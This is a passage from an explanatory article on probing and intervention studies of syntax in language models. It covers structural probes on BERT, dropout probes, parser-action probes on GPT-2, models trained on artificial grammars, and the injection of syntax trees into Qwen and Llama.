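| Pair of words | Distance with "was" | Distance with "were" |
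|---|---|---|
| boy – dog | 3 | 1 |
| saw – boy | 1 | 2 |
| boy – falling | 2 | 1 |
| dog – falling | 1 | 2 |

The experiment has five steps.

1. Run BERT on the sentence up to some layer and keep the activations.
2. Choose a tree, here the one for "were", and compute the error of the distance probe against it.
3. Keep the probe fixed and change the activations by gradient descent to reduce this error. Stop when it has not improved for 5,000 steps.
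4. Put the changed activations back and run the remaining layers.
5. Add up the probabilities of the words that fit "were" and compare the total with the one from the original activations. Then repeat everything with the tree for "was".

For a linear probe, it is easy to see what step 3 does. The probe may put "boy" and "dog" at a squared distance of 3, when the chosen tree requires 1. A small gradient step then changes the activation of "boy" by

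−2*η* *B*ᵀ*B*(*h*_boy − *h*_dog)

and that of "dog" by the opposite amount, where *η* is the step size. The words move towards each other along the directions that the probe reads, until the mapped difference between them has shrunk to about 58% of its original length (1/√3). The other 44 pairs of words in the sentence exert similar pulls at the same time.

Tucker and colleagues tested 243 sentences of this kind on the larger BERT, with a separate probe for every layer. They tried the linear depth and distance probes and two distance probes with extra non-linear layers. Using the best probe, which had three layers, to move the activations towards the tree for "were" made plural verbs significantly more likely at layers including 6 to 14. From layer 4 to layer 21, plural verbs were more likely with this tree than with the one for "was".

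A second set of sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap may hold a noun or pronoun, such as "she", or an adverb, such as "immediately". With an adverb, "the vet" is the subject of "ran". Moving the activations towards the syntax tree for that reading made adverbs more likely.

The linear distance probe had a weaker effect than the non-linear ones, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses something like tree distance to predict words. Depth also carries less information about the choice than distance does. In the example, the tree for "were" puts "boy" and "dog" one level deeper, but their depths alone don't show which word each one depends on.

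The method failed on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. Given "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?", the model's answer should depend on whether "with the telescope" attaches to "saw" or to "boy". The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree did. Trees rebuilt from the changed activations had the intended shape, so the procedure had changed the syntactic information that the probe read. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model did not use this information, but said they could not prove it.

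### Redundant copies

A year later, in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), they gave a different explanation. A model may store the same information more than once, and the probe may read one copy while the model uses another. Their example is an activation made of two identical halves. If the probe has weight 0 on the first half and weight 1 on the second, gradient descent changes only the second half. If the later layers read only the first half, the output stays the same, even though the model depends on the structure.

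To test for redundancy, they estimated how much information the activations of the smaller BERT contain about each word's depth. Using the fourth layer, they measured it for the whole activation of 768 numbers and for each half separately, in units called nats:

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to fill gaps | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained further to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
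| Trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Each half of an activation contains nearly as much information about a word's depth as the whole, so most of that information must be in both halves. The estimates look too high. An activation can contain 2.8 nats of information about a quantity only if the quantity has more than 16 possible values, even if all are equally common, and the depths of words in ordinary sentences are more concentrated than that. The exact amounts are therefore doubtful, but half of an activation is plausibly enough to find a word's depth.

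Their solution is a "dropout probe", which sets a random part of each activation to zero during training, with a different part for each batch. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever that copy was missing, so the probe learns to use all the copies. Gradient descent through the trained probe then changes every copy.

With 40% of each activation hidden in training, the depth probe had a clear effect on the gap-filling BERT and now affected the question-answering model too. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the question-answering model included "the men" in its answer more often when the activations had moved towards the tree in which both groups were tall. The effects were weaker for sentences like the one with the telescope.

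Dropout made the probes worse at reading trees, so better parsing can't explain the larger effects. The probe with the highest UUAS is therefore not necessarily the best one for testing whether the model uses the structure. Longer training may explain part of the change from the 2021 results. Tucker and colleagues trained the new probes for up to 100 passes instead of 30, and the distance probe had a small effect on the question-answering model even without dropout.

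They also used the method to improve the model's answers. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the answer is the cabinet, but with "were" it is the keys. Changing the activations at layer 4 to fit the correct tree raised the model's score on 288 such questions. This is better evidence that the model uses the tree than a change in the output alone, because damage to the activations would rarely make answers more accurate, and a general bias towards one of the two nouns would help with one version of the question and hurt with the other.

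The models that judge whether one sentence follows from another did not respond to any of the probes. Two versions always predicted that "The keys are green" follows from "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green", and no change to the tree moved their probabilities by more than 1%. One had been trained on examples meant to make it use syntax, and it scored 99% on sentences such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced". Giving it the correct tree for these sentences made no significant difference, but its score had almost no room to improve, so giving it the wrong tree would have been a better test.

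### Changing a parser's next action

Eisape and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-2, using their parser-action probes and sentences that begin "Even though the band left the party". The parser links "party" to "left" in one reading and leaves it unlinked in the other, where the sentence continues with "went on".

The first check was whether the probe and the model change together. In "Even though the band performed the party", "the party" must be the subject of a new clause, because "performed" doesn't normally take it as an object. Replacing "performed" with "left", which can take it as an object, made GPT-2 assign a lower probability to "went on", and the probe's decision shifted in the corresponding direction. But the change of verb alone could cause both shifts, so this does not show that the parser state affects the prediction.

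They therefore changed the activations step by step to raise the probability of a chosen action *a*:

*ĥ* = *h* + *ε*∇ₕ*P*(*a* | *h*)

where *ε* is a small step size. They did this before GPT-2 had produced the next word, so the target was an unfinished tree. If GPT-2 uses the parser state, leaving "party" unlinked should make "went on" more likely, and linking it should favour continuations in which the band left the party.

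The neural-network probe with a stack produced both effects at several layers of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. The strongest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest model, where continuations like "went on" became about eight times as likely. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20, so the unit was probably bits. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

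They also tested continuations that fit both readings, such as "that was raging", and a full stop, which fits neither. Changing the parser state had no clear effect on these, as hoped. Neither the probe based on distances and depths nor the probe without a stack changed GPT-2's predictions in the expected way.

This adds to the evidence for a stack from the parsing scores. It differs from the BERT results, where distances worked, but the geometric probe for GPT-2 was linear, while the most effective distance probe for BERT had three layers. Using a three-layer distance probe on GPT-2 could show whether the models differ or only the probes do.

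### How an intervention can mislead

Even if an intervention using the probe changes every copy of the tree at its layer, redundancy can still hide the model's use of the tree. When researchers switch off one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, which is called the Hydra effect. An intervention may also come too late, at a layer where the model has already used the tree to update the activation at the gap. A null result is therefore most informative when the same procedure has an effect in another model or at another layer, and when the model's output depends on the tree.

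An intervention can succeed even if the model doesn't use the structure, because the features that the probe reads may carry other information, which the intervention also changes. In the sentence about the boy and the dog, the gap takes a singular or a plural verb. If the probe also reads whether a noun is singular or plural, moving the activations towards the tree for "were" could make "dog" look more like a plural. "Were" would then become more likely even if BERT never used the distance between the two nouns. The sentences about the vet avoid this problem because their gap takes an adverb or a noun.

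The optimiser can add further side effects. Plain gradient descent through a linear probe changes the activations only along directions the probe uses. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each coordinate separately, so the activations can also move in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Thousands of steps may produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. Tucker and colleagues suspect this is why the probes with the most dropout improved the answers less when the optimisation pushed the error very low.

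Targeting each valid tree in turn addresses some of these concerns, since random damage would not favour the right word each time. One could also make changes of the same size using a probe trained on shuffled trees, or towards a tree that differs only in a part of the sentence that doesn't affect the gap. If either change had the same effect on the verb, the tree would not be the cause.

### Models trained on artificial grammars

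With natural language, nobody knows for certain which tree a model should represent for a sentence. An artificial grammar removes this uncertainty because the program that generates the sentences also produces their trees. Allen-Zhu and Li, among others, have used such grammars to study how models learn hierarchical syntax.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) trained two models of the same design on artificial text. One text came from a grammar that divides documents into segments, segments into sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. Its words were arbitrary symbols, and each document had its own set of common words. The other text had no hierarchy, since each word depended only on the few words before it. Both texts had word frequencies similar to those of real language.

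They fitted structural probes to the model trained on the grammar throughout its training. By the end, UUAS was about 90 at layers 5 to 10 and lower elsewhere. This is higher than BERT's scores of about 80 on English, but the grammar's sentences are simpler. A grammar with few sentence types produces many similar trees, so one would need the score of a majority tree to know how much of the 90 comes from the model.

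The order of events in training is more informative. After about 4,000 steps, the model already gave nearly all its probability to words that the grammar allowed next, but the trees became readable only later. The model could therefore follow the grammar's local rules without the geometry that the probe reads, which may also be how some of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested get BLiMP pairs right. The model's prediction error fell sharply a second time at about the time the trees appeared. This fits the idea that the deeper structure helps prediction, but the timing alone doesn't establish cause. Changing the trees through the probe and measuring the effect on next-word predictions would test this directly, and the grammar gives the correct probabilities for both the original and changed trees.

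The study also helps explain why interventions on language models often reveal redundancy. Rohweder and colleagues argue that hierarchical text offers several separate clues to the same hidden fact, such as a document's topic, and that different parts of a model learn to use different clues. Removing one part then does little harm, because the others still supply the answer. Small models built to test this compensated much more for the loss of single attention heads when they were trained on hierarchical text than when they were trained on flat text. The larger model trained on the artificial grammar compensated even more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. If this explanation is right, ablation is least reliable in the very models that have a hierarchy to find.

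### Adding syntax from outside

If models benefit from syntax, supplying more of it should improve their grammar. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* tests this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. An external parser divides each sentence into nested phrases, and the method averages the word vectors in each phrase. The model's tokens attend to these averages through an extra attention mechanism, with lower layers using small phrases and higher layers using larger ones. A learned gate controls how much phrase information each attention head receives, and tokens cannot attend to phrases that end after them.

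Training has three stages. The first adapts the model to multiple-choice questions without any trees, the second trains only the new parts, and the third trains the model and the new parts together. BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.1% for Qwen and from 80.0% to 84.6% for Llama. The paper reports that syntax improved more than it did with further training without trees. In this case, probe scores (UUAS) improved along with grammar.

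That doesn't show that the more readable trees caused the better grammar. The method writes information about phrases directly into the activations, so a probe could read it back even if no later layer used it. The result also doesn't show that the original models used trees of their own, because the new ones come from a parser that stays attached to the model. Tucker and colleagues provide better evidence that a model uses its own trees, because they improved the question-answering model by changing only its activations and not its weights.

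A simple way to separate these explanations would be to give the trained model the tree of a different sentence of the same length. If BLiMP accuracy stayed as high as it is with the correct trees, the gain would come from the extra training or the added parameters. If accuracy fell, the model would be using the structure it receives.
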